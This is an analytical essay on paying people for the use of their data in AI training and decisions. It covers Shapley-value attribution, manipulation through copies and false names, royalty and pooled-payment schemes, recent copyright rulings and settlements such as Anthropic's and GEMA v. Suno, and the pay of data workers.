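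A bank with a simple credit-scoring model could come much closer to tracing a decision to its data. It could estimate how much each past borrower's data contributed to a refusal, although each contribution would usually be tiny. But those borrowers did no work to teach the model, and few of them lost a job to it. The translators and call-centre agents whom Zanzotto wanted to repay have mostly contributed to large language models, where tracing works worst.

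## How could credit be turned into payment?

Even if a decision could be traced perfectly to the data behind it, somebody would still have to set the total that contributors share, choose a rule for dividing it, and decide who can receive a share. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which offers a faster way to estimate influence, warns that attribution scores alone do not establish that anyone is entitled to compensation.

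### Dividing 90 cents

Suppose a chatbot's answer earns up to 90 cents, depending on which of three contributors' data, A's, B's or C's, the company used for training. With data from any one of them alone, the answer would earn 60 cents. B copied A's work, so using both A's and B's data would still earn 60 cents. C's work is different, so combining it with A's data, B's data or both would earn 90 cents.

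The obvious way to measure each contribution is to remove one person at a time and see how much earnings fall. Without A, the company still has B's copy and earns 90 cents, so A loses her whole payment because someone copied her. B also gets nothing. Without C, earnings fall to 60 cents, so C gets 30 cents and the other 60 go to nobody.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does not depend on the order in which contributors actually joined. Each person gets the average of what she adds when she joins, taken over every possible order.

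| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 40 |

The general formula for contributor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is a group that doesn't include *i*, |S| is its size, *n* is the number of contributors, and *v* is what a group's data earns. A factorial, such as *n*!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to that number, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* then adds. A arrives first in a third of the orders and adds 60 cents. In a sixth of them, only C arrives before her, and she adds 30 cents. In the rest she adds nothing, so her value is 60/3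 + 30/6 = 25 cents.

Unlike the removal test, the Shapley value always distributes the full amount, here 25 + 25 + 40 = 90. But B gets as much for copying as A gets for the original, because the formula depends only on what each person's data earns, not on how that person got the data.

The formula also leaves open who counts as a contributor. Suppose the data earns nothing without the company's engineers and computers, and vice versa. If the company counts as a fourth contributor, it gets 57.5 cents, C gets 17.5, and A and B get 7.5 each. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), which proposes Shapley shares as royalties for copyright owners, accepts that developers may reasonably keep a fraction of the revenue because training is expensive. This concession is sensible, but in this example it could cost A, B and C almost two thirds of their money.

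### Estimating the value of data

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would earn. Three contributors can form seven groups, but 30 can form more than a billion, and finding each group's value may require training a model.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, made the calculation manageable by sampling. Their program puts the contributors in a random order, adds their data one at a time, and records how much the model improves at each step. Once further data hardly changes the model's performance, it stops and counts the remaining contributions as zero. It repeats this with new random orders and averages each contributor's results. They measured value by the model's performance on test cases, so a company would still have to convert that value into money.

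In one test, researchers valued medical data from 22 British health centres. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value, meaning that on average it made the model worse. Age was the best predictor overall, but Nottingham's healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age. A payment scheme would have to decide whether such a centre gets nothing or owes money. Charging it would be harsh, since its records could be accurate.

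The Shapley value suits per-decision repayment because a contributor's values for separate cases add up to her overall value, provided the model's overall score is the sum of its scores on those cases. A company could therefore calculate her share once a month and, in principle, reach the same total as if it had calculated her share for each answer.

The value of her translations also depends on everyone else's data. If a thousand other people upload similar translations, hers will be worth less. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) proposes averaging the value of a piece of data over the datasets that a company might have drawn from the same source. This would make her income steadier, but it would pay her for what translations like hers contribute to a typical model rather than for what hers contributed to the model that made the money.

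Larger numbers require further shortcuts. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) describes a hierarchical approximation that handles tens of thousands of data points, and tests it on dividing revenue among five sellers, who together held 10,000 records. Removing one seller's records lowered the model's accuracy by between 0.74 and 1.61 percentage points, and the paper judges the fairness of a division against these losses. That standard is defensible when sellers' records don't overlap, but for A and B, whose records do, the correct payment to each would be nothing. Five sellers also require only 31 trained models for an exact result. For ten thousand call-centre agents and a large language model, the company would have to rely on error-prone estimates of influence.

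### Copies and false names

Now suppose B doesn't exist and A submitted the copy herself under another name. If she had submitted her data only once, A and C would get 45 cents each. With the copy, A collects 25 cents twice, so she gains 5 cents and C loses 5. A second copy would bring A's total to 52.5 cents. As she added more, her total would approach 60 cents and C's payment would fall towards 30.

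Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that this is a general weakness. If data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing new, an owner who submits a copy under a second name never lowers her total Shapley value and may raise it. The more names she has, the more likely one of them is to join early, when a contribution adds most. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) showed the effect with images of handwritten digits. As one party added copies of its images, its combined value rose and the honest party's fell.

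Han and colleagues also examined the Banzhaf value, which averages what a person adds over all possible groups, giving each group equal weight. Under this rule, A gets 45 cents with or without her first copy, and further copies reduce her total. But her first copy cuts C's payment from 45 to 37.5 cents, leaving the company with 7.5 cents. If the company scales up both payments to distribute the full 90 cents, A gets about 49 cents and again profits from copying.

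The removal test penalizes copying much more heavily. A would get 30 cents without the copy and nothing with it. But a rival could wipe out A's income by uploading a copy of her work.

Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, nevertheless make a case for a rule of this kind. They consider a platform with a fixed budget, whose contributors take part only if the payment exceeds their private costs. If the platform divides the budget by Shapley value, there may be no stable outcome, because whoever takes part, someone would do better by joining or leaving. If it pays people in proportion to the value that would be lost without them, a stable outcome always exists. When each person's costs are small compared with the budget, the platform gets at least about half the value of the best group it could have afforded. In the example, A and B would both earn nothing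 until one of them left, and the other would then get 30 cents. The rule doesn't favour the original, so A might be the one to leave.

A person can profit from using false names even without copying data. Suppose two people's data is worth 90 cents together and nothing separately, as with the two halves of a set of translations. Each person then has a Shapley value of 45 cents. If one of them splits her half between two accounts, and the answer needs all three parts, each account gets 30 cents and she collects 60. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an example like this to prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable in all cases.

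Their remedy is to group copies and near-copies and value each group as a single contributor. In their tests on artificial data, people who submitted copies under false names received 1.74 times what they would have received honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, but only 0.96 times with grouping. In the example of A, B and C, grouping gives A and B 45 cents together and C 45 cents, so A gains nothing by inventing B.

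But if B is a real person who independently wrote something very similar, the two of them share 45 cents instead of 50. Grouping also doesn't detect someone who splits dissimilar material between accounts. To detect this, Burnat and Davidson point to evidence about the people behind the accounts, such as linked logins or identity checks.

They also show that a fixed cost for each identity limits how many false names are worth creating. The cost would deter fraud less under per-decision repayment, because the fraudster pays it once but collects the gain repeatedly. If a second verified account costs $10 and brings in 5 cents per decision, the fraudster recovers the cost after 200 decisions.

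### Royalties, pools, fees and unions

Per-decision repayment is only one way to pay contributors.

| | What the company must know | What contributors get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision repayment | Whose data affected each answer, and how much | A share of each sale | Errors in the trace become errors in pay |
| Pooled royalties | Who belongs to the pool, and any weights | A share of the period's revenue | Pay follows individual contributions only loosely |
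| Flat fee | Whose data it is licensing | An agreed sum, usually in advance | Contributors don't share in later success |
| Collective bargaining | Whom the group represents | Whatever the group negotiates | The group still has to divide the money |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out when musicians should get a royalty and when a fixed fee would be better. Their royalty is a share of the revenue that an attribution method assigns to a musician's whole catalogue. They recommend a rate of *I*/*α*, capped at 1. *I* measures how well the method's scores predict the catalogue's true contribution, and is normally between 0 and 1. *α* measures how much the musician dislikes an uncertain income. With an *I* of 0.8 and an *α* of 2, the musician would get a 40 per cent royalty, plus a fixed fee to make up the rest of what she needs to accept the deal.

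To find realistic values of *I*, Zhang and colleagues trained a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues and then retrained it without each catalogue in turn. At most one of the 22 artists was traceable enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. For the median artist, *I* was only about 0.05, which gives a rate of roughly 2.4 per cent when *α* is 2. Two attribution methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of around 1,000. A company that paid in proportion to the raw scores would therefore have to justify its choice of method as well as its royalty rate. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and written melodies instead of recordings, no artist was traceable enough.

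In this framework, a company that cares only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, however good its tracing, because it would have to pay musicians extra to accept an uncertain royalty. A royalty makes sense only if somebody, such as a regulator, also wants musicians' pay to reflect their contribution. Zanzotto wants that, but he can't expect better tracing alone to bring it about.

Other proposals tie payment to use more loosely. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) suggests royalties based on actual use, instead of or in addition to upfront licence fees, and expects AI companies to find this attractive if courts stop them from using copyrighted work without consent. *Content ARCs* (2025) describes contracts in software that would pay a creator whenever an AI system accesses or copies a licensed work. This avoids having to trace answers, but a company might access a work once,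 in training, and then profit from it for years.

*TripleWin* (2025) takes the revenue a company makes by selling the same model many times, converts it to a sum on the scale of one sale, and splits that sum among the datasets according to their Shapley values. The stated aim is to keep data payments from growing merely because there are more buyers. Zanzotto, by contrast, wants payments to continue for as long as the model earns money.

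Wührl and colleagues combine two kinds of payment in what they call a moonshot for creative writing. Every writer whose work a company uses in training would appear on a public list and get a negotiated share of a licence fee. A writer would also get credit and a tiny extra payment when the model suggested something substantially similar to a rare creative element in her work. This limits tracing to the cases where it is most likely to succeed. But similarity is an imperfect measure of contribution, as *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) points out for music. The call-centre agent would also probably get only a share of the licence fee under such a scheme.

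A pool is simpler, but it may have side effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work, such as pictures, alongside AI output trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator stays only while her own work sells, and she takes her data with her if she leaves. The platform therefore keeps the price of human work low enough for her to make sales. If the law requires the platform to share AI revenue, that income is enough to keep her there. The platform then raises the price of human work, and customers switch to AI until she sells nothing. Both creators end up with more money, but consumers are worse off.

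This theoretical result applies to platforms that sell both kinds of work, and it assumes that creators can withdraw their data. The call-centre agent can't withdraw hers, so she doesn't have that protection to lose. Still, Zanzotto proposes repayment as a remedy for job losses, and in this model repayment makes people more likely to lose their customers, even though it compensates them for the loss.

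Luo and colleagues find that equal shares of the pool can keep displaced creators on the platform even if their data contributes little. Shares weighted by contribution may be too small to do so. Weighting follows Zanzotto's principle more closely, but may pay too little to the people with the fewest other resources.

Collective bargaining changes the size of the payment as well as its form. If only A and C supply data, each can threaten to cost the company 30 cents by leaving, since the other's data would still earn 60. Together, they can threaten the full 90. Weyl and colleagues report that organisations for bargaining over data, such as data unions, trusts and cooperatives, are increasingly forming with government support in India and Taiwan. A union would still need a rule for dividing what it wins, but its members could choose one that requires no tracing, such as equal shares or pay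 for hours worked.

### Under $6 a year

When a company has a very large number of contributors, each gets little, however it divides the money. Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, that OpenAI's sales were running at almost $70 billion a year, though the figure is uncertain because it came from unnamed sources. If OpenAI paid a tenth of $70 billion to its users, and there were 1.2 billion of them (a number assumed for illustration), each would get $5.83 a year, or about 49 cents a month.

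This is not a forecast, because a tenth is an arbitrary share and OpenAI's users aren't the same people as those whose data trained its models. A tenth of profit would be less, and nothing in a year with a loss.

Contributors with larger shares would receive much more. A publisher whose archive earned a thousandth of the same $7 billion would receive $7 million. If the whole sum went to 100,000 professional writers and translators, the average payment would be $70,000. Repayment could therefore support a fairly small group of people whose work is valuable and easy to identify, but it couldn't replace wages for everyone who has answered an email or reviewed a hotel, which Zanzotto seems to hope it could.

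### Would people work better?

Zanzotto offers no evidence for his claim that per-decision repayment would make people handle difficult and odd cases better.

Unusual work has an advantage under a rule that rewards what each person adds. Suppose the telephone company sets aside one cent per answer for its agents. Customers make a common billing complaint 10,000 times a year, and a thousand agents have supplied equally good transcripts about it, so each earns 10 cents. An odd complaint comes up only ten times a year, but just one agent has dealt with it, so she also earns 10 cents. Zanzotto is right that an odd case can pay as well as a common one. But 10 cents won't persuade anyone to spend an extra half hour on it. The incentive would be strong only for someone with rare knowledge that many customers need.

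The agent would also have to predict the payment while doing the work. She doesn't know which complaints will recur, how many colleagues will solve the same problem, or whether the company will still use her transcripts in two years. She also can't count on being rewarded for careful work when the trace is unreliable.

In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a high enough royalty rate reduces a musician's effort, because the uncertainty eventually outweighs the higher expected reward. They derived this mathematically, not by observing musicians. They also show that musicians who overestimate how well the company can trace their work put in too much effort, while those who underestimate it leave.

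A contributor who does respond to the incentive may open a second account instead of working better. That is easier than handling a difficult complaint well, and under the Shapley value it can bring in more money. A telephone company that wanted better service could pay its agents a bonus in the month they provided it. The agents would know what to do and how much they would get.

Zanzotto's claim is most plausible for people who already produce work to sell and own the rights to it, such as songwriters and textbook authors. They are used to uncertain royalties, and a valuable catalogue could earn enough to influence what they write next. The claim is less plausible for most of the unaware knowledge producers he wanted to help, because their data is a by-product of something else.

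### Identity, privacy and keeping the records

In 2017, Zanzotto called clearly identifying people on the web "mandatory" for repayment. Fraud is another reason to identify people, since stricter identity checks are the best protection against false names. Someone who has posted under a pseudonym for years might have to give it up to collect a few dollars.

A separate organisation could reduce the privacy problem by holding the list of names and bank accounts, while the AI company saw only codes. But if a former patient receives money whenever a hospital's tumour detector uses her scan, anyone who sees her bank statement may still guess that she had a scan for cancer. A record of each decision could also expose the customer whose question triggered the payment. A monthly payment from a large pool reveals much less, so pooled royalties would fit Zanzotto's demand for privacy better than the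 per-decision repayment he proposed.

The blockchains he recommends may not help. Encryption can hide what a record contains, but a shared record that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with people's right under the GDPR to have their personal data erased.

Privacy is easier to protect before data is sold. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) proposes assessing data quality without exposing the data, and keeping the raw data encrypted until both sides sign a contract. This could work for a clinic that wants to sell its records, but it is too late for a hotel review that a company copied years ago.

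Contributors would also want to check that they had received the right amount. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the usual methods require access to the model's internals, which developers may be unwilling or unable to share. Without that access, a translator couldn't recalculate her own share. An independent auditor might do it for her if the company kept the scores, the random settings behind them, and a log of the model's answers. That log would contain a lot of private information.

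Ownership records are cheap to store. A label of 100 bytes for each of OLMo-2-32B's 3.2 billion training documents would take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) describes attaching such identifiers to licensed images so that a company can count how often it uses them. The larger cost is making sure that each label names the right person and updating it when she moves, sells her rights or dies.

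Suppose it costs $1 to verify a contributor and 25 cents to send her a payment. In the first year, verification and monthly payments would use up $4 of the average user's $5.83, while a single yearly payment would leave her $4.58. Sending a half-cent payment after every decision would cost 50 times as much as the payment itself, so even a company that calculated repayment for each decision would have to let the balance build up first. If it paid out only at $10, the average user would wait about 20 months for her first payment.

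## Who is credited or paid for training data today?

In late November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began paying writers whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. The novelist Courtney Milan said she had received her first instalment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). The money comes from a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known in an American copyright case.

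### What is Anthropic paying for?

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He considered the training transformative, meaning roughly that it put the books to a new purpose. But he also ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than seven million pirated books in a "central library". Damages at trial could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, and Anthropic settled before the trial.

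The authors are therefore being paid because of how Anthropic obtained its copies of their books, not because it trained Claude on them. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that Alsup also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. If a company bought a second-hand novel for $10 and scanned it this way to train a model, it would owe the novelist nothing under this ruling, however much the model earned.

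The Anthropic settlement pays about $3,000 a book. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Milan put the first instalment at about $2,200 a book, or roughly 70 per cent of the total, with the rest due early in 2027. Everyone with rights in a book must share the money paid for it.

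The Anthropic settlement pays about the same for a plumbing manual that Claude draws on every day as for a novel that has never affected an answer. This is the opposite of paying for each decision a book informs, but it made the settlement practical, because the parties needed a list of the books Anthropic had downloaded and didn't have to work out what each one had contributed to Claude.

The authors also get no share of Anthropic's later success. Infobae reports that the company raised about $93.5 billion when it floated on the stock market, and the settlement equals 1.6 per cent of that. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, but this doesn't undo the training. The settlement gives it no licence for future training.

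Even with books, it has been hard to establish whom to pay. Vigdor, in *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement*, describes authors who accuse their publishers of trying to deprive them of part of the money. Textbook authors are especially frustrated, and unclear records and recent changes of ownership complicate the payments. Claimants had until 20 November to dispute an allocation, according to the settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Disputed books dropped out of the first round of payments, and if the claimants can't agree, a neutral official appointed by the court can settle the matter.

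Zanzotto's ownership-aware file system would have to store the owner of every piece of data. Owners disagree even over books, which have title pages and contracts, so ownership would likely be harder to establish for a call-centre transcript, which has neither.

### What have other American courts decided?

Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because the parties settled, no higher court will review it. Some authors and publishers left the settlement to sue Anthropic separately, and music publishers are demanding $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs and other works.

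The Third Circuit, the first federal appeal court to rule on AI training, reached a different result, though in a case about a different kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court judgments. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival, so it hired another company to turn headnotes into roughly 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. On 29 September 2026, the court held that using the headnotes this way was not fair use.

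Courts weigh four factors in fair use cases. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that only the nature of the headnotes, which are published and mostly factual, favoured Ross. The other three factors did not, because Ross had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw does, copied more than it needed even though the judgments themselves were freely available, and harmed Westlaw's market.

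The last factor matters most for payment. The court also counted harm to a second market, the developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. If other courts do the same, they will count the unpaid licence fee as harm when an AI company trains on someone's work without a licence. The argument is somewhat circular, because companies are more likely to buy such licences if they expect to be liable without them. But it lets owners claim harm without showing that the model's output resembles their work, which matters in cases like this one, where Ross never showed its users the headnotes.

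The ruling may not apply to chatbots. Ross's product retrieved existing passages rather than generating new text, and according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court expressly distinguished the product from generative AI. Whether training a chatbot on books is fair use remains open. A lower court still has to decide what Ross owes.

### Songs that a model can sing back

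GEMA, which collects fees for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, has won two cases in Munich. In one, the regional court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 over song lyrics by nine German authors. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the court treated lyrics memorised in a model's parameters as copies, even though the model stores them only as probability values. OpenAI has appealed.

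The second case, decided on 31 July 2026, was against Suno, whose software generates songs from short text prompts. GEMA entered the lyrics, style and title of well-known songs without specifying any melody, harmony or rhythm, but the court recognised the originals in the music Suno's software produced. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the six songs in the case.

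Suno argued that its model contains only mathematical patterns. The German court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original recording and still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

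The Munich court also applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and rejected Suno's claim of fair use. It found Alsup's ruling, and a similar one in *Kadrey*, different from this case because the models in those cases had not substantially reproduced the training material for users.

This reasoning helps composers whose songs a model can reproduce, but it does much less for a composer whose work helped Suno's model learn something about harmony but can't be recognised in its output. She may have contributed as much as the writers of "Daddy Cool", and under Zanzotto's proposal Suno would have to pay her too.

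Suno has to disclose its revenue and pay damages, but the court has not yet set the amount and Suno can appeal. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reports that the company was on pace in February for $300 million in annual revenue. One per cent of that would be $3 million, or about $32 for each of GEMA's roughly 95,000 members if divided equally. Besides damages for six songs, GEMA wants AI companies to license its whole repertoire, which would create something like the pooled royalties that musicians already receive from radio.

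### May a chatbot use the news?

The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet ruled on generative AI, but it should do so soon in a case against Google. The publisher Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued over the use of its news articles by Google's chatbot Gemini. On 3 November 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court on how to decide cases, published his view in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). The opinion isn't binding, but the Court follows most such opinions, according to *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026).

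Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses them anyway, and thinks EU law generally allows companies to train models on protected work under the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that the exception applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the owner hasn't opted out. The Munich court had held that the exception doesn't cover memorised songs. Szpunar and the court could both be right if the law permits training but not a model that keeps retrievable copies.

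The opinion is more promising for publishers where it deals with chatbots' answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini often looks up articles and uses them to write its reply. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, Szpunar thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets round a paywall, or if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. In his view, the chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it fails to take credible measures against it.

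If the Court agrees, Google might have to pay for some of Gemini's answers. That would tie payment to what a chatbot does for its users, as Zanzotto wants, but it would cover much less. If a local newspaper spends six months establishing that a bridge is unsafe, and a chatbot then tells a thousand drivers about the danger, its operator owes the newspaper nothing as long as the chatbot reports only the facts. Copyright and the related right of press publishers protect how something is expressed, whereas under HitAI people would be paid for the knowledge itself.

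Call-centre agents have the same problem. The useful part of an agent's transcript is her method for solving the billing error, and copyright doesn't protect such methods. Zanzotto recognized this when he proposed extending copyright to unaware knowledge production, and none of these rulings brings the law closer to that. Szpunar says that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of the consequences of AI.

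Reserving rights gives owners some bargaining power, since a company that wants their work then has to negotiate. The hotel guest is in a weaker position than a publisher because her review is on someone else's website. If that site blocks AI companies and then sells them access, it gets the money.

### Licences and shared revenue

AI companies have also bought licences before a final ruling, sometimes to end lawsuits. Warner Music settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025 and agreed to a licensing partnership. Suno's rival Udio has settled with both Warner and Universal. Suno is still in litigation with Universal and Sony. How much a singer gets from a deal like these depends on her contract with the record company.

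Book and newspaper publishers have sold licences for flat fees, which do not depend on how often a model uses a work. In November 2024, HarperCollins confirmed a deal in which an AI company offered $5,000 per book for three years of training use. The author and publisher would split the fee equally, and authors could refuse. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million in cash and credits from OpenAI over five years.

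Other schemes base payment on use. In August 2025, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, announced a subscription called Comet Plus and promised publishers 80 per cent of the revenue. It said it would pay them when people visited their sites, when its search answers cited them, and when its AI agents used their articles. Because the scheme pays for access and citation, an article that Perplexity cited but barely used could earn as much as one that supplied the whole answer.

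ProRata, the company behind the search service Gist, estimates how much each publisher's material contributed to an answer and shares half of its revenue with publishers in proportion. Of the schemes described here, this is the closest to Zanzotto's, because it traces each answer to its sources and pays them for it. But it covers only publishers who have joined, and only the articles that the service retrieves for an answer. The people whose writing trained the underlying language model get nothing, probably because their contributions are much harder to trace.

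### People hired to make data

Companies pay the people they hire to label images, transcribe recordings and check a model's answers. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, whose data are now mostly historical, cites an International Labour Organization estimate that these workers earned an average of $3.30 an hour. Freelancers who did more complex work online earned $7.60.

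Conditions varied greatly by country. In Venezuela, where inflation had ruined local wages, very low-paid tasks were still attractive because platforms paid in hard currency. This work was the main source of income for three quarters of the workers surveyed. Power cuts and old computers made mistakes more likely, and workers could go unpaid if they made one. In Madagascar, most workers were employed by small companies that served French clients. They had better wages and social protection than the informal economy offered, but around half of their pay was a performance bonus. In France, over two thirds of workers used the work to supplement other income, and more than one in five lived below the poverty line.

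*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of workers on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker. The workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month from platforms, while the Egyptian minimum wage was about $147 a month.

The comparison with the minimum wage needs some care, since these workers' monthly income was low mainly because they worked few hours. They averaged only 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and their hourly rate of $1.22 was slightly more than the Egyptian average of $1.01 that Raymond and colleagues give. Many might have liked more work, since 83 per cent said financial need was their main reason for doing it, and half of the women checked for new tasks more than once a day. Their earnings were also unpredictable, and nearly half of those who reported the previous month's earnings had made less than $30.

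Raymond and colleagues also compare the Egyptian rate with a 2018 international average of $4.43. This comparison can't show whether pay in Egypt has fallen, because the average covers many countries.

Workers can have difficulty collecting their pay. One said Clickworker held his earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal. He then had to wait until the start of the next month to transfer them to his card. Another 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect what platforms owed them.

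Bargaining is harder still, as another worker recalled that people who complained together about a cut in rates "took a ban". Lanier and Weyl's data labour unions would need protection against such bans, and Egypt's 2025 labour law doesn't provide it. Raymond and colleagues find that the law leaves platform workers without a guaranteed minimum wage or a way to resolve disputes.

Unlike most of Zanzotto's knowledge producers, these workers agreed to do the work and are paid for their effort. But they are paid before the model is trained, and the payment never increases, even if the model earns money for a decade. A single book in the Anthropic settlement brings in about as much as the average Egyptian data worker earns from platforms in 51 months. Authors and publishers own something that Anthropic copied unlawfully, while data workers are paid by the task for work that the client keeps, so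 the difference has little to do with how much either contributed to a model.

### Employees and users

Employees whose ordinary work becomes training data usually have a weaker claim than authors do. For example, Westlaw's editors wrote headnotes, which are summaries that help lawyers find cases, and Ross's contractor turned them into training material for a competing product. The court found the headnotes original enough for copyright protection. But Thomson Reuters owns the copyright, so any damages will go to the company, and the ruling does not require it to pass them on to the editors.

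In the United States, employers normally own the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. A telephone company that trains a chatbot on its agents' written replies therefore probably owns the copyright in those replies. It doesn't need a licence from its agents, and it could sell one to someone else. An agent who wants to be asked or paid has to rely on her employment contract, a union or data protection law. Data protection law may limit how her employer records her, but it doesn't entitle her to a share of what the company earns from the chatbot.

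Some chatbot users can choose whether their conversations are used for training, but are not paid if they allow it. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations from consumer accounts unless users turned this off, and that it would keep the conversations of those who allowed it for up to five years. Users who know about the setting can refuse. Those who accept get the same service as everyone else and no money, even if their corrections of Claude's mistakes improve the next model.

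The setting is also of limited use for the kind of data Zanzotto described, because it applies only to what she types from now on in one company's product. It doesn't cover the hotel review she wrote ten years ago or an email of hers that a friend pastes into another chatbot.

### Would disclosure or a compulsory licence help?

People can't claim payment unless they know that a company used their data. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) raises this problem in discussing the Like Company case. It argues that a lack of evidence of use doesn't show that no use occurred, and calls for enough transparency to let publishers check.

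Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train them. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and, for data collected from websites, the largest 10 per cent of the domains. They don't have to list individual works.

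A large newspaper could probably find its name in such a summary. A small Hungarian news site might fall below the cut-off, and the hotel guest would learn at most that the company had copied the site where she posted her review. The summary describes what went into the model, not how much any of it affected an answer. It could therefore support a demand for a licence fee, but couldn't be used to calculate how much to pay people for their data's part in a decision.

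A compulsory licence would avoid the need to prove each use. In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one in a consultation paper. AI companies could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owners could not refuse. The companies would pay royalties once they made money from their models. A central body would collect the royalties and distribute them through organisations representing the owners.

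This has clear advantages over lawsuits. An author wouldn't have to show that a company had pirated her book or that a model could recite it, and a small company would know in advance what it had to pay. Like Zanzotto's proposal, it would have the state compel companies to share their revenue. However, it would take away owners' power to refuse, which is most of their bargaining power, even from authors who object to AI on principle and don't want the money.

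The royalties would still go to owners of copyrighted work. A compulsory licence could in principle cover call-centre transcripts and loan records too, but whoever distributed the royalties would have to find far more people than the Anthropic settlement required.

### How close does any scheme come to per-decision repayment?

The table shows what each main arrangement pays for. The licence and revenue-share terms are as reported or announced on the dates given above.

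| Arrangement | Who gets paid | For what | How much | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | Authors and publishers | Pirated copies of their books | About $3,000 a book, shared | A court settlement after training |
| *GEMA v. Suno* | GEMA | Copying songs in training, in the model and in its output | Not yet set | A ruling that Suno can appeal |
| HarperCollins licence | Author and publisher | Permission to train on a book | $5,000, split equally | Agreement to a three-year licence |
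| Perplexity's Comet Plus | Publishers | Visits, citations and use by agents | 80 per cent of the subscription revenue | Access and citation |
| ProRata | Publishers who have joined | Their part in an answer | Half of revenue, shared among them | Each answer |
| Data work in Egypt | The worker | Finished tasks | $1.22 an hour on average | A client's acceptance of the task |
| Chatbot conversations | Nobody | – | Nothing | – |

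None of these meets Zanzotto's standard of repayment for each decision. ProRata comes closest on timing, but it pays publishers for articles it retrieves rather than for training data. The Anthropic settlement pays people whose work went into training, but only once and for a different wrong. Data workers are paid to make training data, but never for what a model does with it.

The arrangements also favour people who already had something to sell. Authors, publishers and record companies could sue or negotiate because they held legal rights in their material before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Hotel reviewers, people who answer questions on forums and the bank's former borrowers get nothing from any of these schemes. The call-centre agent gets only the wage her employer paid her for taking the calls.
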